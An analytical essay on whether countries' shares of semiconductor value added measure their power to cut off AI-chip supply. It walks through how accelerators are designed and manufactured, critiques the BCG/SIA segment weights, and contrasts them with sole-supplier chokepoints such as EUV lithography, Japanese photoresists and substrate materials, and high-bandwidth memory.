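# Semiconductor value added as a guide to leverage over AI chip supply

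## What value-added shares count and how an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models; Nvidia's data-center processors are the best-known kind. No country makes one alone. An American firm designs the circuits with mostly American software, a Taiwanese factory prints them with a Dutch machine and Japanese chemicals, and a Korean firm supplies much of the memory that sits beside the processor. Governments have begun to restrict sales at several of these steps, which has given value-added shares a political use.

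A country's value-added share is its portion of the total value added in making semiconductors. On the usual figures, the United States had 38% in 2022, while Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the European Union each had 11% or 12%. These shares are different from coercive leverage, which is the ability to change another state's or firm's conduct by cutting off supply or threatening to. Arguments about leverage usually focus on chokepoints, which are steps or inputs that buyers need and can get from only one or very few suppliers or countries. A country could have a large chip industry with few chokepoints, or a small one with many, so we need to know exactly what the value-added figures count before using them to judge who could stop whom from getting AI chips.

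### From design software to a working accelerator

The work begins with a design firm. Nvidia is "fabless": it designs and sells chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out and check billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and they save time by licensing ready-made circuit blocks (core IP) from other firms. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), the main study of the supply chain as it stood in 2019, estimates that developing a top smartphone chip takes hundreds of engineers several years and may cost well over $1 billion. The finished design is a set of files, which mask makers turn into photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

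A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then takes over. For leading accelerators this is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the island's chip industry, describes AI processors moving from TSMC's 4-nanometer to its 3-nanometer process between late 2025 and 2026, with TSMC for the time being close to the only supplier. (The nanometer figures once referred to a part of the transistor. They now just label generations.)

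The foundry starts with a bare silicon wafer. Machines deposit a thin film on it and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the resist, and a chemical developer washes away the parts that the light has altered. Gases or liquids etch the film where the resist no longer covers it, and ions fired at the wafer change the electrical properties of the exposed silicon. The foundry repeats this cycle hundreds of times, layer by layer, until the last passes lay down the metal wiring. Varas and colleagues count 400 to 1,400 steps in all and put the total time at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. For the finest layers of an accelerator, the foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints smaller features than older machines can. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines.

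Most of the equipment and materials are used in fabrication. A chip factory, or fab, uses more than 50 kinds of machine and as many as 300 different inputs, including wafers, photoresists, gases, acids and polishing slurries. An installed machine runs for years, although it needs parts and servicing, whereas a fab has to keep buying materials such as photoresist because it uses them up.

Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the other main component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on a base chip that manages data transfer with the processor. The three suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, all of which design and fabricate their memory. HBM production also depends partly on Taiwan, since TSMC makes base chips for HBM and Micron uses the island as a core production site.

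Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very dense wiring, then mounts the whole assembly on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. In conventional packaging, a contractor cuts up the wafer and seals each chip in a protective case. That work is cheap and labor-intensive, while CoWoS is more like fabrication. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), the follow-up to the 2021 study, found that only a limited number of companies could assemble products of this general type. After testing, the accelerator goes to a server maker, whose work falls outside the semiconductor industry's accounts.

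### What the segment weights measure

Value added is the value of a firm's or industry's output minus the cost of the energy, materials and services it buys from others. The remainder goes to wages, profits, taxes and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Subtracting purchases prevents double counting. If statisticians added up sales instead, they would count the price of a silicon wafer in the wafer maker's revenue, again in the foundry's, and a third time in the price of the finished chip. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science-statistics office, uses this standard definition but applies it to a class of industry that also includes circuit boards, so its national shares are not directly comparable with the ones discussed here.

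Suppose a design firm sells an accelerator for $30,000 and pays out $10,000 of that, which is split among the foundry, the memory maker, the packager and all the suppliers behind them. The firm's value added is $20,000, two-thirds of the chain's total. If demand surges and the firm raises its price to $35,000, its value added rises to $25,000 and its share to 71%, while the combined share of its suppliers falls from 33% to 29%. The chip is still made the same way, and the firm needs its suppliers as much as before. A value-added share therefore partly reflects who can charge a high price. That could make it useful if high prices are a sign of market power, but it isn't the same as measuring who depends on whom.

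The segment weights that most people quote come from the two reports above, which the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of the US chip industry. For 2019, Varas and colleagues estimated about $290 billion of value added worldwide. The weights are shares of this total, with 50% for chip design, 24% for wafer fabrication, 11% for equipment, 6% for assembly, packaging and testing, 5% for materials, and 4% for EDA software and core IP. The subtraction makes a large difference for materials. Suppliers sold about $52 billion of them that year, but a 5% weight comes to less than $15 billion. Margins also explain part of the ranking. Between 2016 and 2019, fabless design firms had a gross margin of about 50%, compared with 17% for packaging contractors.

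For 2022, Varadarajan and colleagues give design 56%, fabrication 19%, equipment 12%, assembly 6%, materials 5%, and EDA and core IP 3%. The differences from the 2019 figures probably don't reflect a shift of value from factories to designers, because a second exhibit in the 2021 report, which breaks value added down by region, already uses exactly these weights for 2019. The 2021 report therefore has two sets of weights for 2019, five or six points apart on the largest items, and Varadarajan and colleagues seem to have reused one of them for 2022. Differences of that size are best treated as noise in the method.

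A more serious problem is that the 2022 breakdown describes the industry before the boom in AI chips. It was still the one in circulation in June 2026, when *Taiwan at the Core* reprinted it. Annual equipment sales were $64 billion in 2019, and SEMI, the trade association of equipment and materials makers, reports $135 billion for 2025. TSMC's revenue grew by 36% in 2025 alone. Sales of accelerators have also risen sharply, so it is hard to say which way the shares have moved.

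### How a national share adds up

BCG and SIA calculate a country's overall share by multiplying its share of each segment by that segment's weight and adding up the results. In the calculation below for the United States in 2022, "logic" covers processors of all kinds, and "discrete, analog and other" covers parts such as diodes, voltage regulators and sensors.

| Segment | Segment weight (%) | US share of segment (%) | Points added to US total |
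|---|---|---|---|
| EDA and core IP | 3 | 68 | 2.04 |
| Design: logic | 30 | 65 | 19.50 |
| Design: discrete, analog and other | 17 | 41 | 6.97 |
| Design: memory | 9 | 25 | 2.25 |
| Equipment | 12 | 47 | 5.64 |
| Materials | 5 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Wafer fabrication | 19 | 10 | 1.90 |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 6 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Total | 101 | | 38.93 |

The published total is 38%. The small gap comes from rounding, since the printed weights add up to 101. Design supplies nearly 29 of the 39 points, about three-quarters of the American total, and logic design supplies half of the American total.

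The same arithmetic gives odd results for equipment and materials. European firms hold 18% of the equipment segment, which has a weight of 12%, so equipment adds only 2.2 points to Europe's total of 11%. That includes ASML, whose machines are needed to make any current accelerator. In the exhibit, Japan holds 12% of the materials segment, which has a weight of 5%, so materials add 0.6 of a point to Japan's total of 12%. Equipment adds five times as much.

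Value-added shares correctly show where the income from chipmaking arises, and Europe does earn only a modest part of it by selling machines. But they don't measure how many other suppliers a buyer could turn to, or how long switching would take. Economists had noticed a related gap before export controls made it topical. *Global Supply Chains, Value Added and Production Intensity* (Holmström, Kenney and Seppälä, 2021) argues that value added alone is not enough to show how important production is, and also examines how much of their operating profit firms reinvest in growing their assets. The paper is about the standing of factories in a supply chain rather than coercion, but it too objects to inferring importance from income.

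### Headquarters, plants and broad averages

The researchers estimated value added by segment but did not measure it by country. Instead, they divided each segment among countries using one of two proxies, which the table's title does not indicate. For EDA, design, equipment and materials, they used company revenue, assigned to the country where the firm has its headquarters. For fabrication and assembly, they used installed capacity, assigned to the country where the plant is located.

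One product can therefore be credited to two countries for reasons that have little to do with where people did the work. Micron's Taiwanese-made memory counts as American in the design row and as Taiwanese in the fabrication row. TSMC has two fabs in mainland China, and their capacity counts toward China's share of fabrication. Its Arizona plant, in volume production since late 2024, would raise the American share in any new edition. Equipment is counted by headquarters, so ASML's revenue counts as European, even though the light source in its EUV machines comes from Cymer, an American subsidiary, and North America is home to 27% of the firms that supply the machines' parts. A firm's headquarters and the location of its plants both affect which government can give it orders or shut a plant, but a single total that mixes the two counting rules doesn't show either kind of control clearly.

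Another problem is that the materials row appears to count customers instead of suppliers. According to the exhibit's notes, the row goes by company headquarters, and it shows Taiwan with 28%, China and South Korea with 18% each, Japan with 12%, the United States with 9% and Europe with 6%. But the text of the same report places most of the leading materials companies in Japan, the United States and the EU. The row's figures probably come from SEMI (2023), which reports where chipmakers bought their materials in 2022. Converted to percentages, those purchases are 28% for Taiwan, 18% each for China and South Korea, 9% for North America and 6% for Europe, the same as in the exhibit. SEMI's remaining two figures are 10% for Japan and 12% for the rest of the world, and the exhibit has these two swapped.

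If so, Japan's 0.6 of a point is too low, perhaps by a lot. If Japanese firms held half of the materials segment, Japan would get 2.5 points. But materials have a weight of 5%, so even supplying all the world's wafers, photoresist and other chip materials would give Japan at most five points, about a quarter of what the United States gets from logic design.

Capacity is also an awkward measure of fabrication because it ignores the value of what is made. A wafer of simple power chips counts as much as a wafer of AI processors of the same size. By capacity, China led the world in 2022 with 24% of fabrication, ahead of Taiwan with 18%. Below 10 nanometers, the range that includes accelerators, Varadarajan and colleagues put 69% of capacity in Taiwan and 31% in South Korea. That range has little effect on the overall shares because it is such a small part of the total, 2% of world capacity in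 2019. For revenue, *Taiwan at the Core* gives TSMC 72.3% of foundry sales in the first quarter of 2026 and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, 5.1%, although foundry sales leave out memory makers and others who fabricate chips for themselves.

Every row averages in this way. American firms have 65% of logic design, but in 2019 they had over 90% of the advanced processors within it, the group that includes AI accelerators. Europe's 18% of equipment includes one company with 87% of the lithography market. Discrete, analog and other chips have a weight of 17%, but they go largely into phones, cars and industrial machinery, and an accelerator needs only some of them. A country could gain or lose several points in that category without affecting the supply of AI chips.

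The BCG and SIA researchers counted concentration separately from value added. Varas and colleagues found more than 50 points along the chain where one region held 65% or more of the world market, and the 2024 report repeats the figure. Of their examples, 38 are types of equipment, with the United States leading in 23, Japan in 12 and Europe in 3, including EUV lithography. Equipment thus accounts for most of the known points of concentration, though it earns only an eighth of the industry's value added. The list also includes photoresist, silicon wafers and specialty gases, which the researchers note are essential to chipmakers despite their small share of value added.

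The slides accompanying BCG and SIA's later report, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), label all of these points chokepoints. The definition given earlier is stricter, because it also requires that buyers need the item and have almost nowhere else to get it. If one region has 65% of a market, others supply the remaining 35%, and the region's own share may be split among competing firms. Varas and colleagues say that the level of risk varies from point to point, but they count a type of tool with three rival American makers the same as a type with one Dutch maker.

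## The case that value share tracks power

These problems with the count would matter less if the countries that earned more from chips also had more power over their supply. Even a rough measure of income could then show which countries can cut others off, and people in and around the chip industry often write as if it does. In 2021 a Forbes columnist described the makers of EDA software and core IP as "very powerful generators of economic value, which illuminates their crucial role in the industry", in an article reposted by CSET, Georgetown University's technology-policy center. The columnist also wrote that China's modest position in packaging, a low-value segment, gave it no significant leverage.

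Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022) set out the industry's case more fully in *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership*, written for BCG and SIA. They argue that a lead in design brings "stronger security" and a greater ability to shape technical standards, and they warn that the United States is losing market share. They also call for $20 billion to $30 billion of public investment, so SIA had a reason to present market share as a national asset. By security they mean better chips for weapons and less risk of tampering, not the ability to coerce anyone, though their argument could be extended to coercion in a few steps.

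### Why a large share might bring power

High margins are evidence of scarcity. A buyer who could get an equally good chip elsewhere would not pay a designer far more than the chip costs to make, so a designer that keeps charging such prices probably has customers who can't easily leave. The economist Abba Lerner put this into a formula in 1934. For a firm that sets its price to maximize profit,

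(P − C) / P = 1 / e

where P is the price, C is the cost of making one more unit, and e is the percentage of sales the firm would lose by raising its price 1%. Palma and colleagues put the gross margin of US chip firms at 59% in 2020, 11 points above the rest of the world. If gross margin is a fair stand-in for the left-hand side, US firms would lose about 1.7% of their sales for each 1% rise in price, and foreign firms about 2.1%.

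By this measure, American firms' customers are slightly more captive, but the calculation probably overstates the difference. Gross margin does not subtract research spending, and design firms spend about 20% of their revenue on R&D, twice the rate in fabrication or equipment. Part of their margin therefore goes to recovering that cost. Designing a chip for the newest process cost $29 million in 2006 and $542 million in 2020.

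The second argument for the value-share view is that the same spending also funds the research that keeps rivals behind. Palma and colleagues call this a "virtuous cycle of innovation". US chip firms put 18% of their revenue, or about $37 billion, into R&D in 2020, and the better products brought in more revenue. In AI chips, the gap in funds is now enormous. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, expects $12 billion of sales in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia had a $500 billion order backlog for 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Governments can make up some of the difference, but offsetting a gap of this size would take a very large subsidy. Palma and colleagues estimate that public money pays for 30% of chip design and R&D in the main competing regions, compared with 13% in the United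 States.

A government with a large chip industry also has firms, engineers and customers that others depend on. US-headquartered companies employed about half of the world's chip design engineers in 2021, and 40% of those engineers worked abroad. Suppliers need American buyers too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025. If forced to choose, TSMC or SK hynix would readily pick those four customers over Huawei.

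In practice, though, suppliers could sell to both American and Chinese customers until a government made them choose. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect. The memory makers made these sales even though their American customers were already far more valuable to them than Huawei was.

### The American record

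The best evidence for the value-share view is that the country with the largest share has also imposed the widest chip restrictions. The United States first restricted manufacturing equipment and particular companies, then advanced AI chips in general in October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, in April 2025 extended them to a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and partly loosened them later that year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The Netherlands and Japan have restricted lithography machines, but neither has tried anything as broad.

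American designers' share of accelerators is also much higher than the 38% overall figure suggests. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic, compares the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025 by computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. These convert each chip's peak speed into a number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, so the four American firms had 97% of the total. Including smaller Chinese designers would lower that figure a little, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering the same five companies, could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Neither would bring the American share close to 38%.

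But the United States alone is a weak test, because it differs from the others in many ways besides the size of its chip industry. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the EU are a harder test because their value shares are nearly equal. If value share tracked power over AI chips, these five would have about equal power, yet China has spent years trying to get around its lack of Dutch machines, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory.

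### Design or design software

Even American leverage may not come from the segments that earn the most. If power were proportional to value added, American chip designs would be about 14 times as useful for coercion as American EDA software and core IP.

Suppliers of chip design software seem harder to replace than accelerator designers. A company that wants accelerators can at least consider several designers, including its own engineers, but one that wants to design a leading-edge chip has had to rely almost entirely on a few American firms for electronic design automation (EDA) software. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to a database of chip inputs, gives the United States 96% of the EDA market, based on data from around 2021. CSET researchers found in the same year that Chinese designers used American tools for all their chips. The US government briefly cut off EDA sales to China in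 2025, so it evidently thought the software worth withholding.

The argument from margins also favors EDA. A segment's share of value added depends on its sales as well as its margin, so a small segment can have very captive customers and still account for little of the total. The Forbes columnist noticed that investors paid 35% more per dollar of earnings for EDA firms than for fabless designers, and concluded that EDA was among the West's strongest sources of leverage. That is a reasonable inference from valuations, but it doesn't support ranking countries by value-added share.

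EDA has limits as a chokepoint too. Lin points out that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design logic chips in meaningful quantities, even though American companies dominate the software. Software and IP are also easier to transfer and use than a bus-sized machine.

### Chinese accelerators as a substitute

Chip design is hard to monopolize because a country can train, hire or rent most of what it needs. Since TSMC opened in 1987, designers have been able to pay a foundry to make their chips instead of building a fab. People do most of the design work, and they can change employers or countries. High margins also attract new competitors, including customers. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power by the end of 2025, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*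 (2026).

China has many designers as well. They delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei made about half of them, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon each shipped more than 100,000. Nvidia is still well ahead in China by that count, but Huawei leads in Epoch AI's figures, which measure computing power and exclude smuggled chips.

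Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, and there are far fewer of them. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the two firms' current chips and its median estimates of their 2026 output. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
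| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

At 8-bit precision the Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100, and Huawei's total output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations claimed in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimates don't support that, because a hundredfold increase from 880,000 would be 88 million, not far below what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

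Most of the gap seems to come from memory and manufacturing rather than design, which makes these figures weaker evidence for the value-share view. Epoch AI identifies HBM as the tightest limit on Huawei's production. About 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM, another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Because China's leading foundry, SMIC, lacks advanced lithography machines, its process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next generation uses. Huawei also cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because too many of the larger dies made by SMIC would have been defective.

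A teardown of Huawei's previous leading chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei could design an accelerator without an American designer's help, but it had trouble replacing the Taiwanese and Korean parts.

Design explains some of the difference in speed. The B300 has roughly twice the silicon area of the Ascend 950. The remaining factor of about three comes from transistor density, clock speed, power and circuit layout, and Epoch AI does not separate their effects. Software is probably the stronger argument for design as a chokepoint. Developers program Nvidia chips through the company's CUDA software, which demanding users have helped debug for years. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.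 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

This obstacle may be shrinking. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips in April 2026. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek also did some of the model's training on Huawei's chips. It isn't clear which part, which matters because the initial training on trillions of tokens is much more demanding than the later stages.

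### Withholding the chip or the means to make it

The American rules restrict sales of accelerators, which denies buyers a finished product, and sales of lithography machines, HBM and foundry services, which denies them the means to make one.

Losing access to finished chips hurts buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. But buyers have ways to respond. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Other buyers turn to Huawei, which gives the company revenue and bug reports. Beijing has also told Chinese technology companies to keep their Nvidia hardware for operations abroad. A threat to withhold chips is much weaker when the buyer's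 government is already turning them away.

Withholding the means of production affects all Chinese chip designers at once. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba need the same scarce Chinese HBM as Huawei, so another good design team adds little to the country's output. Withholding these means also makes refusing to sell China finished chips more effective, because Huawei could fill much more of the gap if it had free access to TSMC and Korean memory. Some of the means are American, including EDA software and several kinds of fabrication tool, and extraterritorial rules let the US government restrict many of the others. Little of that power comes from chip design, which accounts for half of value added.

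### What a large share does provide

A high value share is better evidence that a country can sustain a restriction than that it can hurt the target with one. Palma and colleagues warned in 2022 that export restrictions would reduce US firms' sales and so weaken their research. Nvidia has since lost nearly all of its Chinese data-center business. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, the company says it is "effectively foreclosed" from that market and assumes no data-center revenue there. Yet when H200 sales stalled in early 2026, Nvidia moved the capacity to chips for American customers, and chief executive Jensen Huang expected at least $1 trillion of sales from its two newest chip generations through 2027. A smaller firm, or Nvidia in a slump, would have had much more trouble absorbing the loss.

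The research funds matter too, although their effect is slower. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, even as China makes more HBM. TSMC's better processes account for part of that, but Nvidia can also afford a new design every year or two.

Durable leads of this kind have ended before. In 1990, six of the ten largest chip companies by sales, excluding foundries, were Japanese. By 2020, none were, though Japan still led the world in a dozen types of chipmaking equipment.

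## The case that power lies with the only supplier of an input

Japan's chip companies lost their sales lead decades ago, but chipmakers still can't print an advanced chip without Japanese chemicals and machines. Proponents of the bottleneck view think this dependence matters far more than the lost sales. If only one firm can perform a necessary step, that firm can stop every later step, however little its own step earns. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of market concentration from AI models down to minerals, Akimitsu (2026) reasons that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it.

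Supporters of the view usually document the lack of other suppliers with market shares, and often take buyers' need for the input for granted.

### From Hirschman to weaponized interdependence

The idea dates back at least to 1945, when the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. One of his main cases was the power Germany gained over the smaller countries of southeastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought much of what they exported, often at good prices, until they needed German trade far more than Germany needed theirs. Hirschman called this power the "influence effect". It came from Germany's ability to interrupt the trade, and it was greater the more a partner gained from trading and the longer and more painful it would be to find a replacement.

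This argument almost reverses the value-share view. A state that earns little from a trade loses little by stopping it, so a small share of value added could even make its threat to cut off supply more believable, provided the buyer would suffer.

Hirschman also wanted to measure dependence. According to UC Press's summary, one chapter of the book calculates how far each country's trade was concentrated on one or a few markets or sources of supply. That work led to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares, on which a sole supplier scores 10,000. Antitrust agencies now use the index to judge mergers, but it began as a measure of political vulnerability. The book "sank like a stone", in the economist Barry Eichengreen's words, and economists rediscovered it only when governments began using trade as a weapon again.

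The modern version of the argument comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who named it "weaponized interdependence". They argued that many global networks concentrate power, whereas earlier scholars had mostly expected networks to spread it by making everyone depend on everyone else. Firms prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and large intermediaries learn faster and have lower costs, so traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes this as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

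Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own private system. Its competitors didn't want to depend on that system, so a group of European and American banks built SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and nearly all banks depended on it.

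Farrell and Newman say little about chips, and their argument fits chips imperfectly. SWIFT is useful to a bank because other banks use it, but a chipmaker would buy a lithography machine that nobody else used if it worked as well as ASML's. The chipmaker's position is closer to relying on a foreign good that has no substitute supplier, an older and simpler kind of dependence that Farrell and Newman distinguish from the kind they describe. Some of the forces in their account do apply, though. The leading supplier of a chip input learns from every customer, spreads its research costs over more sales and pulls further ahead. Farrell and Newman also stress that the chokepoint effect is different from the power of a large market, and people use this distinction to argue against value-added shares as a guide to leverage.

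### The inputs to an accelerator

The table lists the inputs that people most often describe as bottlenecks. Sales are for 2025 or a recent year. Suppliers rarely report sales of a single product, so most figures are rough, especially those for the laser and the Japanese materials.

| Input | Use | Approximate yearly sales | Main suppliers and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Prints the finest circuit layers | €11.6 billion | ASML, 100% |
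| Scanner optics | Guide and focus the light | Over €4 billion, including older types | Carl Zeiss SMT, all of ASML's supply |
| EUV drive laser | Turns tin into light-emitting plasma | Under €1 billion | Trumpf, 100% |
| Photoresist | Records the projected pattern | $3 billion, all types | Japanese firms, about 90% |
| EUV mask blanks | Plates on which mask makers draw the pattern | Under $1 billion | Hoya and AGC, nearly 100% |
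| Resist-coating machines | Coat, bake and develop the resist | $3 billion to $4 billion | Tokyo Electron and Screen, 96% (about 2021) |
| Substrate film | Insulates wiring beneath the chip | $0.5 billion | Ajinomoto, over 95% |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Keeps the substrate flat | A few hundred million dollars | Nittobo, a large majority |
| HBM | Feeds data to the processor | $35 billion | SK hynix, about 57% |
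| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | $10 billion | TSMC, about 90% |

### ASML and the firms behind it

EUV machines are the best case for the bottleneck view. In each machine, a laser turns about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into plasma, which emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. Intel, TSMC and Samsung wanted the technology enough to buy a combined 23% of ASML in 2012 and help pay for its research. ASML shipped its first system for high-volume production in 2018.

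ASML's main competitors, Nikon and Canon of Japan, challenge it only in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese engineers are working on an EUV machine, but ASML is still the only company that sells one. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, so a newcomer would have to catch up with machines that keep improving.

EUV accounted for 48% of ASML's system sales that year, according to Tom's Hardware. The company expects EUV sales to grow by more than 45% in 2026, to about €17 billion, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at only around 65 standard EUV machines and planned to add 30% for 2027. It was considering a further 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year, but customers kept raising their forecasts, according to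 Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Some customers are already discussing machines for 2029 and 2030, and even the richest chipmakers have no other supplier.

When a sole supplier sells to a few huge customers, its margin is a poor guide to how much they need it. ASML's gross margin was 52.8% in 2025, below Palma and colleagues' 59% for American chip firms, so Lerner's formula would suggest that ASML's customers are slightly less captive than those firms' customers. That can't be right for EUV. ASML's margin also covers older machines and servicing, and the company has reason to charge less than it could, because two customers accounted for 38% of its 2025 sales and it needs them to keep buying for decades.

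ASML itself depends on sole suppliers for critical parts. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany as its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement. Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines ASML can build. ASML says it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship or couldn't make optics for a prolonged period. The German laser maker Trumpf is the only supplier of the laser that hits the tin, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source around it. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, but it considers second sources for many EUV parts economically impractical because the parts are so complex and specialized.

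The only supplier of a necessary input has something closer to a veto over the output than control of it. If controlling the input meant controlling the output, as the bottleneck view holds, then ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf and every other firm in the table with no real rival would each control the world's AI accelerators, and they can't all have control in the ordinary sense. A veto is also harder to use against one country the further the supplier is from the final product. ASML can refuse a particular Chinese chipmaker. Zeiss sells its EUV mirrors only to ASML, so by itself it can stop every EUV machine or none of them, and stopping them would destroy its own business too. Leverage over one country probably requires selling directly to that country's firms, or having a government that can set conditions on what customers do with the finished product.

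### Japanese resists, mask blanks and coating machines

An EUV machine can't print anything without photoresist. EUV resist has to form clean lines little more than ten nanometers wide using far fewer photons than older resists. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm make most of the world's advanced resist, and Japanese-owned firms supply nearly all of the EUV type. JSR has belonged to a state-backed Japanese fund since 2024, so the government has a direct stake in this supply as well as the power to regulate it.

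The mask is made from a special blank. Ordinary materials absorb EUV light, so the mask has to be a mirror, with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon on glass that barely expands when heated. A tiny flaw in those layers can appear in every chip the mask prints. Hoya, a Japanese company, makes most of these blanks, and AGC, also Japanese, makes most of the rest. Lin puts Japan's share of advanced photomasks at only 53%, with 40% for the United States and 7% for Taiwan. Counting finished masks would therefore miss most of the dependence on Japan, because American and Taiwanese mask makers buy Japanese blanks.

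Resist-coating machines, or tracks, stand beside the scanner and pass wafers to and from it. They spread the resist, bake it and develop it after exposure, and small errors in thickness or temperature change the width of the printed lines. Two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, had 96% of the market for EUV and deep-ultraviolet tracks in Lin's data. German, Chinese and South Korean firms make less advanced tracks. A chipmaker with an EUV machine from the Netherlands would still need a Japanese track to use it.

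For coercion between states, two competitors in one country are nearly the same as one supplier. Competition between Tokyo Electron and Screen helps their customers on price but gives them little protection against a cut-off, because the Japanese government can require both companies to get export licenses. The same applies to some American tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research together had the entire market for electrochemical coating tools, which deposit metal for a chip's wiring, and Applied Materials had most of the market for the rapid heating tools that several fabrication steps need.

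### The film and cloth beneath the chip

The substrate beneath the processor and memory contains many layers of fine copper wiring. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes the film that insulates those layers. Its chemists developed the film in the 1990s from their work on resins. The film needs to stick to copper, stay smooth enough for very fine wiring and survive repeated heating. Substrate makers have built their processes around it. Accelerators use a lot of the film because their substrates are large and have many layers. Sekisui Chemical, also Japanese, sells a competing film but has only a small market share.

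The core of the substrate contains woven glass. Silicon expands very little as it warms, but ordinary glass cloth expands more, and on a package as large as an accelerator the difference can bend the substrate and break its connections. Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes a glass fiber that expands much less. To match it, competitors have to melt a difficult glass at high temperatures, draw it into very thin threads with almost no bubbles, and weave the threads without damaging them.

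By early 2026, AI demand had exceeded Nittobo's output, and makers of phone chips were competing with makers of accelerators for the cloth. The shortage arose because Nittobo couldn't add furnaces fast enough, not because any government had restricted supply. It is decent evidence that buyers need this particular cloth, since they would otherwise have switched. It is weaker evidence of political leverage, because Nittobo was trying to sell as much as it could.

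### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

The supply of HBM and advanced packaging is also concentrated, but neither is cheap or obscure. HBM is one of the most expensive parts of an accelerator. Its makers thin their memory chips, stack a dozen or more and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. A fault in any layer can spoil the whole stack, so a manufacturer with slightly worse chips gets far fewer good stacks.

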